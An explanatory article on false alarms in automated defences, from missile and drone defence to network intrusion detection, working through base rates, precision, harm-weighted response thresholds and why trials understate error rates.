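# False alarms in automated defences: mistaken threat identification and the harm of automatic response

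## From detection to response: how automated defences work

An automated defence is a system that looks for signs of attack and can carry out some or all of the response by machine. Examples include missile batteries, rapid-fire guns on warships, counter-drone lasers and security software that cuts a computer off from its network. These systems sometimes classify a harmless object or activity as a threat, which is a false positive, or classify a real threat as harmless or fail to detect it, which is a false negative. A false positive takes someone a few minutes to check if the system only displays warnings, but a system that can also fire a missile or suspend an account can destroy an airliner or lock a hospital out of its records in response to the same error.

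At least 89 militaries operate air defences of some kind, according to an estimate cited in *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), a study of 28 air defence systems.

### The five steps

Militaries call the actions from first detection to attack the "detect-to-engage" sequence, or "kill chain" (Work, 2021, *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*). The sequence can be divided into five steps: detect, track, classify, decide and respond.

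Detection of an aircraft approaching a military base begins when a search radar receives an echo from it, say from 80 kilometres away. A single echo carries little information, because a flock of birds or a patch of rain can return one too. The computer then links successive echoes into a track, which is a running record of one object's position, speed and height. It later adds an identity to the track. If two aircraft cross, the computer may attach one aircraft's identity to the other's track, and every later step will use the wrong identity.

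The computer classifies the track by comparing its speed and course with information that people loaded beforehand. Bode and Watts describe a check against approved engagement zones, which take account of the flight paths of civilian and friendly military aircraft. Some systems also send the aircraft a coded radio question called IFF (identification friend or foe). The computer then gives the track a label such as friend, unknown or hostile.

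The next step is to decide whether to shoot under the rules of engagement, the orders that set out when a unit may use force. If several tracks look hostile, the computer ranks them by rules its designers set in advance. A launcher then fires an interceptor. This use of a weapon against a track is called an engagement, and it can't be undone once the interceptor hits.

A suspicious login passes through the same steps. At three in the morning, an employee's account signs in from a country where the employee has never worked. Monitoring software records the event (detect) and links it to what the account does next, perhaps a password change and the download of 4,000 files (track). A classifier scores the activity's resemblance to an attack at 85 out of 100 (classify). An analyst or a programmed rule chooses what to do (decide), and the software suspends the account or isolates the laptop (respond),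 a step security teams call containment. The first few log entries would be the same whether the employee was travelling for work or a thief had the password.

### Why machines took over the steps

Automation came first to air defence, where it began with detection and later extended to engagement. According to Work, the US military began automating after the kamikaze raids off Okinawa in 1945 and moved faster once it feared atomic bombers. SAGE, the American air defence network of the late 1950s, combined reports from many radars, generated tracks automatically and showed operators which defences were in range, but people still gave the order to engage. In the 1980s, the Army's Patriot missile system and the Navy's Aegis ship defence system added automatic modes that could also select and engage targets, for use in raids that would overwhelm a crew.

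Close-in guns, which protect a single ship or base at short range, had less time to respond from the start. Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer Eilat with low-flying missiles in 1967, and fear of such missiles helped produce the American Phalanx gun, in service since 1980. *Close-in Weapons Systems* (Kunstmann, 2025) reports that the U.S. Navy created these weapons to respond automatically, faster than people can react. According to *MK 15* (U.S. Navy, 2021), Phalanx searches for, detects, evaluates, tracks and fires at targets, then assesses whether it has destroyed them, all without human input.

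A missile flying at the speed of sound, about 340 metres a second, crosses the last 15 kilometres to a ship in 44 seconds, and one flying three times as fast takes 15 seconds. Bode and Watts found reported response times of around six seconds, from detection to engagement, for several close-in systems in automatic mode. They drew partly on manufacturers' marketing, so the figure is a rough guide. A crew that had to discuss each target could easily use up all the time available.

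With drones, the problem is more often their number. *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* (The Straits Times) reports that in a September 2026 speech the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, attributed the spread of cheap, precise strike weapons to factors including cheap computing and commercial manufacturing. A small drone flying at 40 metres a second takes more than six minutes to cover 15 kilometres, which gives an operator time to think if radar detects it at that distance. Forty drones at once leave much less time. Hegseth has also issued guidance meant to reform the Pentagon's slow approvals for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons, according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026).

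The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) normally requires senior officials to review an autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding. It exempts supervised systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles against "time-critical or saturation attacks", if they target only objects, not people.

Network defenders automate their responses for the same two reasons. Malicious software can spread through an organisation before an analyst opens the first alert, and a large organisation may receive more alerts than its analysts can read.

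But the need for speed does not justify automation equally at every step or for every target. The aircraft 80 kilometres out, flying at an airliner's 900 kilometres an hour, is more than five minutes away. Bode and Watts call the demand for ever faster reactions something of a self-fulfilling prophecy, because each gain in machine speed further reduces the operator's part in the decision. That seems too strong for a missile 15 seconds from a ship, but it is a fair warning about applying the close-in gun's logic to slower threats.

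### What IFF can and cannot establish

On 3 September 1939, air-raid sirens sounded over London. Winston Churchill noted in a diary that nobody could be sure whose aircraft were overhead. European Security & Defence's *Who are you* (2023) recounts that the first German bombs fell on the capital 370 days later. Identification friend or foe (IFF) systems grew out of the problem of telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones.

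An interrogator, usually alongside a radar, transmits a coded question, and a transponder on the aircraft transmits a reply. European Security & Defence's *Identification friend or foe* (2022) describes a similar system in civil air traffic control, in which the ground station sends its question on 1,030 megahertz and the airliner replies on 1,090 megahertz with its identity and altitude. The military version must also stop an enemy from faking the reply. DOT&E's *Mark XIIA Mode 5 IFF*, a 2014 assessment by the Pentagon's operational test office, describes a mode that encrypts both question and reply, and adds a random delay to each reply so that signals from aircraft flying close together do not overlap. Just before firing, a crew can send a "lethal interrogation", a last question that draws a reply even from a transponder on standby.

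A valid encrypted reply to an identification friend or foe (IFF) query is strong evidence of a friend, but silence is much weaker evidence of an enemy. Military Wiki calls the name something of a misnomer because IFF can positively identify friends but not foes. Neither an enemy bomber nor an airliner, which carries no military transponder, will answer a military query. A friendly fighter may also fail to give a valid reply because its transponder is broken, it has the wrong code, or a hill blocks the signal.

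The fault can also lie with the interrogating side. DOT&E found that an Aegis system could not come online on schedule during a large joint trial off the US East Coast in June 2013 because the Navy's published procedure for starting the interrogator was wrong. The Navy later corrected the manual. The testers also concluded that both Patriot and Aegis needed to make better use of the lethal interrogation.

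Something similar happens with the login. The software sends a confirmation request to the employee's phone and gets no answer. This could be because an intruder is logging in without the phone, or because the employee is logging in and the phone's battery is flat.

### Four outcomes and a threshold

Any system that sorts things into "threat" and "harmless" can produce four outcomes. It may classify a real threat as a threat (a true positive) or as harmless (a false negative). It may classify a harmless thing as harmless (a true negative) or as a threat (a false positive).

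Most classifiers produce a confidence score, and a threshold turns the score into a verdict. Hostile aircraft tend to score high and harmless ones low, but the two groups overlap. An airliner that strays off its route while descending can look like an attacker, and an attacker can look like an airliner by following an airline route. Any threshold within the overlap will therefore misclassify some aircraft.

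Suppose a classifier scores 100 hostile aircraft and 100 harmless ones on a scale from 0 to 100. The invented numbers below illustrate a general pattern.

| Score needed to count as a threat | Threats caught | Threats missed (false negatives) | Harmless aircraft cleared | Harmless aircraft classified as threats (false positives) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 98 | 2 | 70 | 30 |
| 50 | 93 | 7 | 88 | 12 |
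| 70 | 80 | 20 | 96 | 4 |
| 90 | 55 | 45 | 99 | 1 |

Raising the threshold from 30 to 90 spares 29 harmless aircraft and lets 43 more attackers through. No threshold in the table minimises both kinds of error. To reduce both at once, the designer needs evidence that better separates the scores of attackers from those of harmless aircraft, such as data from a second sensor or a longer look at the track.

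Which row to choose depends on how much harm each error would do, so a ship's captain facing missiles will choose differently from an airport. A system that never fires has no false positives but misses all 100 attackers. In its definition of failure, the Department of Defense states that reducing the risk of unintended engagements to an acceptable level does not mean "never engaging targets". In practice, harmless aircraft also far outnumber hostile ones, so even a false positive rate of 1 in 100 can produce more false alarms than correct ones.

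A designer can set two cut-offs instead of one. When a score reaches the lower cut-off, the system alerts a person. The system may respond by itself only if the score reaches the higher cut-off, called the confidence threshold.

### Who makes the decision

With a human "in the loop", a person approves each response before it begins. With a human "on the loop", the system begins responses by itself while a person supervises and can veto them. With a human "out of the loop", nobody takes part after switching the system on. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) uses these terms, which are common shorthand. An automatic response is one that begins without a person approving that particular case, so the term covers the last two arrangements.

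The Department of Defense calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it engages only targets that an operator has selected. It calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, the weapon can select and engage targets without further intervention, even if an operator can override it. In June 2026 the White House told the department to review and update the directive containing these definitions within 90 days.

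Sources sometimes use the labels "in the loop" and "on the loop" differently. When a machine picks the target and waits for a person's consent, Bode and Watts place the person on the loop. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes the same arrangement as in the loop, in the case of the Altius, an armed drone that can run a whole mission by itself but whose operator reportedly makes the final call. A more dependable test is whether the system fires when the operator does nothing, since the operator then holds a veto, whereas a system that holds fire needs approval. The Altius also shows that the arrangement is often a setting or an order, which a commander can change without changing the hardware.

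A human supervisor's veto can be nearly worthless when time is short. Scharre and Horowitz found that at least 30 countries had or were developing defences with a supervised automatic mode. They concede that the supervisor may be too late to stop the first wrong engagement and may only be able to prevent the next. Bode and Watts argue that when systems operate at machine speed, even a requirement for human approval becomes, in practice, a limited time in which to veto.

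Weapons that act without any human involvement are rarer, but they have been tolerable where there is little to hit by mistake. Work cites CAPTOR, an American deep-water mine of 1979 that listened for hostile submarines and released a torpedo at them. It ignored surface ships, there was no civilian traffic at that depth, and friendly submarines knew where the mines lay. Office networks are full of legitimate activity, yet security software routinely blocks files and accounts on them with nobody watching. The Pentagon's directive does not apply to cyberspace capabilities, so its definitions and reviews do not cover this kind of response.

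Putting a person in the chain does not guarantee a correct decision either. In 1988 the USS Vincennes, an Aegis warship, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 while its commanders were dealing with Iranian gunboats and possible attacking aircraft. Some research attributes the error to mental overload and suggests that better automation for combining the data might have prevented it. Bode and Watts draw nearly the opposite lesson from the history of such systems, arguing that automation has left operators with a small role that is impossibly complex to perform. The two readings are compatible. Human approval is a useful check if the person has time to think and information that the machine has not already processed, and both were scarce on the Vincennes.

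### What a mistaken response costs

- People die: the Vincennes killed all 290 aboard the Iranian airliner, and in 2003 American Patriot batteries killed aircrew on their own side, an error known as friendly fire.
- Services stop, because software that isolates a hospital's server in error cuts off the staff who depend on it just as an attacker would.
- Ammunition runs down: Phalanx carries 1,550 rounds and fires 4,500 a minute, so about 21 seconds of shooting at the wrong things empties it before the real missile arrives.
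- A state whose aircraft comes under fire by mistake may take the shot for a deliberate attack and retaliate.
- Operators who have sat through many false alarms may stop trusting the system and switch off its automatic mode, or ignore the one alarm that is real.

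## Estimating how many alarms will be false

The share of alarms that are false depends on the base rate (the share of real threats among everything the system examines) as well as the classifier's false positive rate (the share of harmless things it misjudges). Real threats are much rarer than harmless objects, so most alarms can be false even when the false positive rate is low. Anyone deciding whether a system may respond automatically needs an estimate of its precision, the share of alarms that are real threats, because that is the probability that an alarm deserves a response.

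### From error rates to precision

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) explains the effect with an imaginary medical test. The test is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. Among a million people, 100 are sick, and 99 of them test positive. So do 1% of the 999,900 healthy people, or 9,999. Someone with a positive result therefore has a 99 in 10,098 chance of being sick, or just under 1%. Most people guess far higher because they overlook how rare the disease is, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy.

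The same steps work for any alarm. Multiply the base rate by the detection rate (the share of real threats that set off the alarm) to get the true alarms. Multiply the harmless share by the false positive rate to get the false ones. Precision is the true alarms divided by all the alarms. With b for the base rate, d for the detection rate and f for the false positive rate, this is Bayes' theorem:

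precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

A second form of the theorem is easier to use in one's head:

true alarms / false alarms = b / (1 − b) × d / f

The last term, d / f, is the likelihood ratio of an alarm, or how many times more probable an alarm is if the object is hostile than if it is harmless. For the medical test it is 99, so a positive result raises the odds of disease from 1 to 9,999 to about 1 to 101. Raising the detection rate, d, from 70% to 100% multiplies the ratio of true to false alarms by only about 1.4, whereas cutting the false positive rate, f, to a tenth multiplies it by ten.

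### Nine missiles among 41,000 sorties

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries engaged all nine enemy ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. Over the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties (individual flights). These figures come from a 2005 report on Patriot system performance by the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the Pentagon.

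Suppose a classifier catches 99% of missiles and mistakes 0.1% of friendly sorties for missiles. If it examines 9 missiles and 41,000 friendly sorties, it will classify about 99.9% of them correctly. On average, it will catch 8.91 missiles and raise 41 false alarms. Its precision, the share of alarms that are real, is 8.91 / 49.91, or about 18%, so more than four alarms in five are false. Precision would still be about 18% if the classifier caught every missile.

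For a precision of 95%, the classifier can raise only one false alarm for every 19 true ones. With 8.91 true alarms, that allows 0.47 false alarms in the whole campaign, or one for about every 87,000 sorties. The classifier would have to mistake friendly aircraft for threats about 87 times less often.

The 99% and the 0.1% are illustrative rates, not measurements of Patriot. The batteries fired on friendly aircraft in two incidents, killing three aircrew. That is one incident for every 20,500 sorties, a far lower rate than the imaginary classifier's. With nine correct engagements of missiles and two mistaken ones of aircraft, Patriot's precision was about 82%.

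Sorties are also a poor measure of the number of chances for error. One flight could pass several of the 60 or so Patriot units, and the Defense Science Board put the possible observations of friendly aircraft in the millions. At an error rate of 0.1%, two million observations would produce 2,000 false alarms. That figure is probably too high, because errors on the same aircraft tend to repeat. A plane with a broken transponder, for example, won't answer any of the batteries it passes. A designer can count sorties, tracks or single radar observations, but has to use the same unit for the base rate and the error rate.

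The Board traced the shootdowns to several failures, including poor IFF, but it also thought the system was poorly matched to the campaign. The batteries ran largely automatically and their operators had learned to trust the software, an arrangement the Board thought suited to heavy missile attacks. The arithmetic supports that view. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles among the same 41,000 sorties, the same imaginary classifier would have raised 891 true alarms and the same 41 false ones, for a precision of 96%.

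### The same arithmetic on computer networks

Axelsson studied intrusion detection, the search for break-ins in the records that computers keep of their own activity. The 1999 paper and its longer journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), describe a hypothetical small site with a few tens of workstations, a couple of dozen users and one security officer who has other duties. Its computers write 1,000,000 log records a day. Two intrusions occur each day, and each leaves traces in about ten records. If ten records count as one event, there are 100,000 events a day, of which two are intrusions, so the base rate is 2 in 100,000.

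If the detector catches every intrusion and misclassifies one harmless event in 100,000, it raises two true alarms and one false alarm a day, a precision of about 66%. With a more realistic detection rate of 70%, the precision is 58%. If the detector misclassifies one harmless event in 1,000, the officer receives 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones. Precision is then about 2%, and Axelsson expects that nobody will care when the alarm goes off.

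Axelsson concluded that a useful detector at such a site needs a false positive rate below about 1 in 100,000 events. Several detectors in published tests had rates ten to a thousand times higher, although a few came close. The conclusion depends little on the particular site, but the assumptions do matter. Axelsson called the probabilities subjective because figures on real intrusions were hard to find. The assumption of ten records per intrusion suits a quick attack over the network. A thief who uses a stolen account for a week leaves traces in many more records, which raises the base rate and makes detection easier.

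The absence of an alarm is less reassuring than it seems. In Axelsson's example with a 70% detection rate, an event that sets off no alarm has a more than 99.999% chance of being harmless. That probability is high because almost all events are harmless, and the detector still misses three in ten intrusions.

Detectors have improved since 2000, but the same calculation still limits them. Alemayehu, Ghanem and colleagues (2026), in *A Deployment-Oriented and Resource-Efficient Hybrid Neural-Symbolic Framework for Explainable DDoS Detection*, tested a detector for attacks that flood industrial networks with traffic. They tuned it to misclassify at most 1% of harmless traffic. On one of their three datasets, 90% of its alerts would be correct if attacks made up 5% of the traffic, 62% at 1% and only 14% at 0.1%. At 340 decisions a second, it would raise about 7,400 false alerts an hour. They call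 this setting too loose for unattended use. Lowering the limit on misclassified harmless traffic to 0.1% cut false alerts to 313 an hour, while the share of attacks missed rose only from 0.08% to 0.11%. Floods of traffic are conspicuous, however, so a designer should not expect such a small rise in missed attacks when the detector is looking for an intruder who is trying to look like an employee.

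Even a low error rate can produce more false alarms than analysts can handle if the volume of data is large enough. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, considers a network that receives 2.5 terabytes a day, or about 120 million packets an hour. A detector that raises false alarms on 0.37% of those packets would produce about 443,000 false alarms an hour. If each analyst handled 12 alerts an hour, the organisation would need almost 37,000 analysts on every shift. This is an extreme case, since it counts each packet separately and covers only detectors that look for unusual behaviour instead of known signs of attack. Grouping packets into sessions would greatly reduce the number. Erbacher also objects to judging such detectors by accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, because harmless packets so outnumber the rest that a detector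 can score well while nearly all its alarms are false.

Precision also depends on what counts as a threat. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues, analyses 115 million network alerts from a US supercomputing centre between 2018 and 2022. Only 0.01% related to successful attacks, and at least another 27% came from failed attempts. About 49% were benign triggers, in which a rule correctly matches activity that has a legitimate explanation, such as the centre's own security scans.

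The precision of those alerts was 0.01% if only successful break-ins count as true alarms, and about 27% if failed attempts count too. The right figure depends on the planned response. If the software will block an outside address that is probing the network, a failed attempt is a proper target, so the higher figure applies. If it will shut down the server that the address probed, only a successful break-in justifies the response, so the lower figure applies. The centre could not simply have raised its thresholds until the unwanted alerts stopped, because the alerts had already missed 4 of the 11 successful attacks in the period.

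### Weighing a mistaken response against a missed attack

Cárdenas, Baras and Seamon (2006) point out in *A Framework for the Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems* that a detector's precision can approach 100% even if it catches almost nothing. The threshold for responding therefore has to be based on the harm that each kind of error does.

Let p be the probability that a particular object is a real threat. Let F be the harm that a mistaken response does, and M the harm that a correct response prevents. Responding causes harm F if the object is harmless, so its expected harm is (1 − p) × F. Holding back allows harm M if the object is hostile, so its expected harm is p × M. Responding is the less harmful choice when

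p × M > (1 − p) × F

which rearranges to

p > F / (F + M)

If a mistaken response does as much harm as a correct one prevents, responding automatically reduces harm on average only when the alarm has more than a 50% chance of being real. If a mistake does nine times as much harm as a correct response prevents, that threshold rises to 90%.

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives a general version of this threshold for any choice between two classes. Acting on the less probable explanation can therefore be rational. For example, a bank may be right to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) describes an equivalent rule that doctors have for deciding whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain.

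Now suppose a track could be an airliner with 176 people aboard or a missile that will kill 20 people unless the battery stops it. Counting only deaths, F is 176 and M is 20, so the threshold is 176 / 196, or about 90%. An alarm with an 18% chance of being real is far below that. If every friendly sortie in the Iraq example had been such an airliner, shooting at every alarm would have saved about 178 people from the missiles, roughly the number aboard one airliner. More than one mistaken shot in the entire campaign would therefore have killed more people than the shooting saved, and the imaginary classifier would have caused 41.

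M is the harm that the response prevents, which may be less than the harm the attack would do. If the interceptor hits only half the time, M falls to 10 and the threshold rises to 95%. The threshold also reaches 95% if the people responsible think killing a bystander is twice as bad as failing to prevent a death. Djulbegovic and colleagues include a similar weight in their version to reflect the preferences of patients who fear the treatment more than the disease.

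The rule gives a stranger answer for a two-seat fighter. With F at 2 and M at 20, the threshold is 9%, so an alarm with an 18% chance of being real is enough to justify firing. Over the Iraq campaign, this policy would kill 82 aircrew and save 178 people on the ground. But an air force that lost 41 aircraft to its own side's batteries in a month would stop flying near them, and troops who depended on its support would die as a result. Counting only the people aboard leaves those deaths out of F. The rule's reliability depends on which harms are included, and weapons can cause many kinds of harm.

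The same rule allows many mistakes when the response is cheap and the threat is grave. Suppose that isolating an employee's laptop costs $400 in lost work and that a successful attack costs $3.92 million, an average that Erbacher cites. If isolation would prevent the whole loss, the threshold is about 0.01%, and the rule allows up to 9,800 mistaken isolations for every attack stopped. If isolation usually comes too late and prevents only a tenth of the loss, the rule still allows 980.

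However, the rule works only if mistaken responses don't accumulate, because it assumes that each does its harm independently of the others. Isolating a thousand laptops in one morning closes the office, while isolating one a day for a thousand days is only a nuisance. The industrial detector with 7,400 false alerts an hour would halt the plant if each alert disconnected a machine, regardless of the rule's result for a single alert. Designers can account for this by calculating F for the number of mistaken responses likely to be in force at once.

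The rule also requires a real probability. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) proves that the best threshold equals the relative harm of a false positive, provided that the classifier's scores match how often it is right. A score of 90 out of 100 therefore satisfies the airliner threshold only if about 90% of objects with that score really are missiles. The proof also assumes a fixed base rate. Finally, the rule only compares responding now with not responding at all, so it leaves out waiting for more evidence, which is often better than either.

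### When the base rate changes

The table applies the formula to the imaginary classifier from the Iraq example, which catches 99% of threats and mistakes 0.1% of harmless objects for threats. Only the base rate differs between the rows.

| Real threats among objects examined | Precision | False alarms for each true alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 101 |
| 9 in 41,009 (Iraq, 2003) | 18% | 4.6 |
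| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 1 |
| 1 in 100 | 91% | 0.1 |
| 1 in 10 | 99% | 0.01 |

A classifier can move through several of these rows in a day. The Iraq figure is an average over 720 hours, with about 57 sorties taking off per hour. Suppose the nine missiles had arrived three in each of three separate hours. In each of those hours the classifier would raise about 3 true alarms and 0.06 false ones, a precision of 98%. In the other 717 hours it would raise about 41 alarms, all of them false. An operator who relied on the average precision of 18% would underestimate the chance that an alarm was real during an attack and overestimate it the rest of the time.

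Location has a similar effect. Suppose one hostile aircraft a month approaches each of two bases, one beside an airport with 500 flights a day and the other at a remote outpost with five. At the airport, the classifier would raise about 15 false alarms a month, and its precision would be 6%. At the outpost, it would raise one false alarm every six or seven months, and its precision would be 87%. Moving a battery from the outpost to the airport without changing its settings would make each alarm far less likely to be correct.

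Many confidence scores assume the base rate of threats in the training data, which may differ from the rate where the system operates. If a developer trains a classifier on equal numbers of hostile and harmless examples, its scores assume that half of all objects are hostile. Elkan gives a formula for correcting such a score, which amounts to converting the score to odds, dividing by the odds of a threat in the training data, and multiplying by the odds where the system is used. For this classifier, a score of 90% means odds of 9 to 1. If only one object in 1,000 is hostile where the system is used, the corrected odds are 9 to 999, a probability of about 0.9%. The correction assumes that hostile and harmless objects still look like their respective training examples. That may be false in wartime, since pilots on both sides change how they fly.

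An enemy can also deliberately change the base rate. Cheap decoys or a flood of clumsy login attempts can hide the real attack among alarms that do not matter. The attacker may instead wait for an ordinary working day. Axelsson repeats old advice among security specialists that a burglar should tackle an alarm system during normal hours, when the guards are used to false alarms. A small real attack could have the opposite purpose, making a crew nervous enough to fire on its own side's aircraft. Cárdenas and colleagues warn that an intruder will start by violating the assumptions the detector relies on. They recommend judging a detector by its performance against the worst type of attack instead of the average one, which is sound advice for a designer who has only peacetime data.

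Often nobody knows the base rate. A site that has never been attacked has no attacks to count, and one that has been attacked may not have noticed every attack. The designer can instead try a low guess and a high guess and see whether the decision changes. If between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 of the objects near the airliner's route are missiles, the precision is between 50% and 91%. The airliner threshold of 90% is inside that range, so a wrong guess could kill people, and the system should not fire on the alarm alone. For the $400 laptop isolation, even a base rate of 1 in 100,000 gives a precision of 1%, which is a hundred times the threshold. The designer can therefore be badly wrong about the base rate and still reach the right decision, as long as there are few enough isolations to manage.

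The estimates of harm should also be varied. Flores and colleagues argue that the relative harm of the two errors is usually uncertain in practice, and they propose testing classifiers over a plausible range of values instead of a single one. If a modest change in either estimate reverses the answer, the formula does not determine whether to respond.

### After an attack

A crew that has just seen a missile land has good reason to believe that the next alarm is real, because missiles tend to come in groups. A crew that ignored this evidence would miss some of the later ones. *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems* (Ulvila and Gaffney, 2003) applies the same idea to network defences: the best setting for a detector depends on how hostile its surroundings are, expressed as the prior probability of an intrusion. But an attack can end without any signal, so a missile crew may not know when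 to lower its estimate of the threat.

Suppose that aircraft fly 57 sorties an hour, as in Iraq, and that an attack, while it lasts, brings three missiles an hour at random moments. A missile has just landed, and the crew thinks there is an even chance that the attack is continuing. Under these assumptions, an alarm at that moment has about a 96% chance of being real, which is above the airliner threshold. Across many such moments, about four alarms in every hundred would be false. But if the attack is already over, every alarm is false, and the crew would fire at the next harmless aircraft that the classifier misjudged, killing the people aboard even though the crew had reasoned correctly.

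The estimate should then fall quickly. If the attack were continuing, there would be only a 5% chance of an hour without a missile. After one quiet hour, the probability that the attack is still under way drops from 50% to about 5%, and a new alarm has a 71% chance of being real. After two quiet hours, a new alarm has an 11% chance of being real. A crew that still treats alarms as 96% certain at that point is making a mistake it could have avoided by taking the quiet hours into account.

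False alarms can keep the estimated base rate of attacks high if a crew or its software logs every alarm as an attack before anyone has confirmed it. Each false alarm then appears to show that the attack is continuing, which makes the next one more convincing. A headquarters that passes the raised alert to every battery spreads the same error to crews who have seen nothing themselves. Designers can limit both problems by counting only confirmed attacks towards the base rate and by making a raised alert level expire after a set time unless someone has evidence for renewing it.

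## Measuring the error rate in trials

The precision formula requires a false positive rate, which evaluators usually measure in a trial by showing the system many harmless objects and counting how many it classifies as threats. This works well for common errors. But the errors that matter most in an automated weapon are so rare that a trial of ordinary size will probably contain none, even if the error rate is too high for deployment.

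### How many error-free trials are enough

Suppose a system misjudges each harmless object with probability p, and each object is an independent trial. The chance of getting through n objects without an error is (1 − p)^n. An evaluator can then ask how high p could be before an error-free result became surprising, conventionally meaning a chance of only 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

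p ≈ 3 / n

The 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3% after 100 error-free trials and about 0.3% after 1,000.

One mistaken engagement during the 2003 Iraq campaign would have meant a rate of 1 in 41,000 sorties. To show beforehand that a system's rate was below that, evaluators would need about 123,000 error-free sorties, or three months of flying by the entire coalition. A single error raises the upper bound on the rate to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of sorties, and the requirement to about 195,000 sorties. Strictly, a system repaired after an error is a new system and its count restarts at zero, though engineers will want to continue the old count.

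Most trials are far smaller. In April 2025 the US Federal Aviation Administration flew more than 100 drones past detection equipment at Cape May, New Jersey. The equipment detected all of them, according to Mobility Engineering's *Regulation and Technology Changes Needed for Drone Detection, Mitigation in US Airspace*. If those flights were 100 independent trials, they would show that the equipment misses fewer than about 3% of such drones. They could not measure the false positive rate, because that requires testing the equipment on harmless objects.

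### Repeated looks at the same object

A radar that looks at each aircraft every four seconds would collect 123,000 looks at 100 aircraft in under an hour and a half. Errors on the same aircraft tend to repeat, so these looks are not independent trials. If errors depend entirely on the aircraft, the evaluator has only 100 trials and an upper bound of 3% on the error rate. Even if the correlation between looks at the same aircraft were only 0.1, the standard statistical correction would leave about 990 effective trials and a bound of 0.3%.

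Image classifiers have the same problem. Shaya (2026) warns in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* that radar images of one vehicle from neighbouring angles are near-duplicates. If a developer splits such images at random between training and testing, the two sets contain almost the same pictures. Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) used 3,316 frames of military footage in *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*. The frames came from 80 videos recorded at two places, so the number of independent trials is probably much closer to 80.

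### Why trials understate errors

A trial can measure false alarms only against the harmless objects its organisers include. Upadhyay, Paudyal and colleagues (2026), in *Controller-Only False Confirmation in Passive RF UAV Link Detection*, built a detector for the radio link between a drone and its controller. They trained it on scans of connected drones and of background signals such as Wi-Fi. In testing, it confirmed 59 of 60 connected drones and rejected all 20 background scans. They then switched on controllers whose drones were off, and the detector reported a connected drone in 30 of 60 scans. The background result was also weak evidence, since 20 error-free scans are compatible with a false positive rate of up to 14%.

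Even when the training data included look-alike scans of a controller without a drone, the detector falsely confirmed a drone in 35% of such scans in testing. A stricter rule cut this to 5%, but it also reduced the share of connected drones that the detector confirmed from 90% to 40% and left 42% of all scans undecided. The trial used three drone models in indoor rooms, so these figures are not estimates for an airfield.

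A classifier can also learn the test site instead of the target. Shaya trained a network to tell 40 civilian vehicle models apart in radar images. It was right 96.8% of the time on new images from the training scenes, but only 22.8% of the time in other scenes. A network given only the background scored 75.6% in the training scenes. Hiding the background instead raised accuracy in other scenes only to 30.8%. These errors were mix-ups between vehicle models, not false alarms, but a weapon's classifier could learn its test range in the same way.

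Shaya also tested the network on vehicles it had never seen from a particular angle. If it had seen most other vehicle models from that angle, it usually misidentified the vehicle as one of them. A harmless vehicle missing from a military library could be labelled hostile for the same reason, and classifiers can assign high confidence to wrong labels for such inputs.

Weather and traffic may also be easier to handle in a trial than in regular use. The Cape May flights took place over water, in daytime and on weekdays only, according to TWZ's *FAA Testing Drone Detection Systems In New Jersey* (2025). At airports, some detectors had produced so many false alarms that large numbers of people had to monitor them, according to an FAA letter reported by Insurance Journal (2018). Some systems may not finish a demanding trial, and an average over those that did would leave them out. In FAA tests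 at five airports, only 62% of the detection technologies completed the programme, according to Defense Daily's *FAA Drone Detection And Mitigation Testing Shows Mixed Results*.

Organisers also tend to check the equipment beforehand, so trials have fewer dead transponders and wrong codes than wars do. The Aegis interrogator that could not come online in 2013 was a useful exception. Unlike the crew of the Vincennes, trial crews are usually rested, expect an attack and know that nobody will die. The enemy also follows a script. Hall (2017) notes in *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety* that operators find it increasingly difficult to predict how a system will perform against an adversary who adapts.

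### False alerts on a network range

Network defenders can rehearse on a cyber range, a network of virtual machines built for staging attacks. In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026), Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues used a range with 37 machines. Simulated employees exchanged emails and opened files while a program attacked the network for two hours. Every 30 seconds, an automated defender could shut down a machine, block its traffic to other parts of the network, or wait. The defender received alerts in the form of "attack steps", such as an attempt to exploit a flaw on a particular machine.

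The researchers measured false alerts by running the network with neither an attacker nor a defender and counting every attack step that appeared as a false alert. Each attack step had an average 1.7% chance of triggering a false alert in each time step without simulated users, and 3.3% with them. A test without simulated users would therefore have missed about half of the false alerts.

These percentages seem small because each applies to a single attack step. *The MAL Simulator* (Nyberg, Berglund and colleagues, 2026), a companion study, modelled networks with about 260 observable steps. A rate of 1% produced about three false observations in every time step, and 3.3% would produce eight or nine. With 1% false positives and 1% false negatives added, the average cost of a simple defender that responded to every alert rose tenfold. The simulator spread false alerts evenly, whereas on the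 range they were more frequent for certain attack steps and on users' machines. Some employees would therefore face far more mistaken shutdowns than the average suggests.

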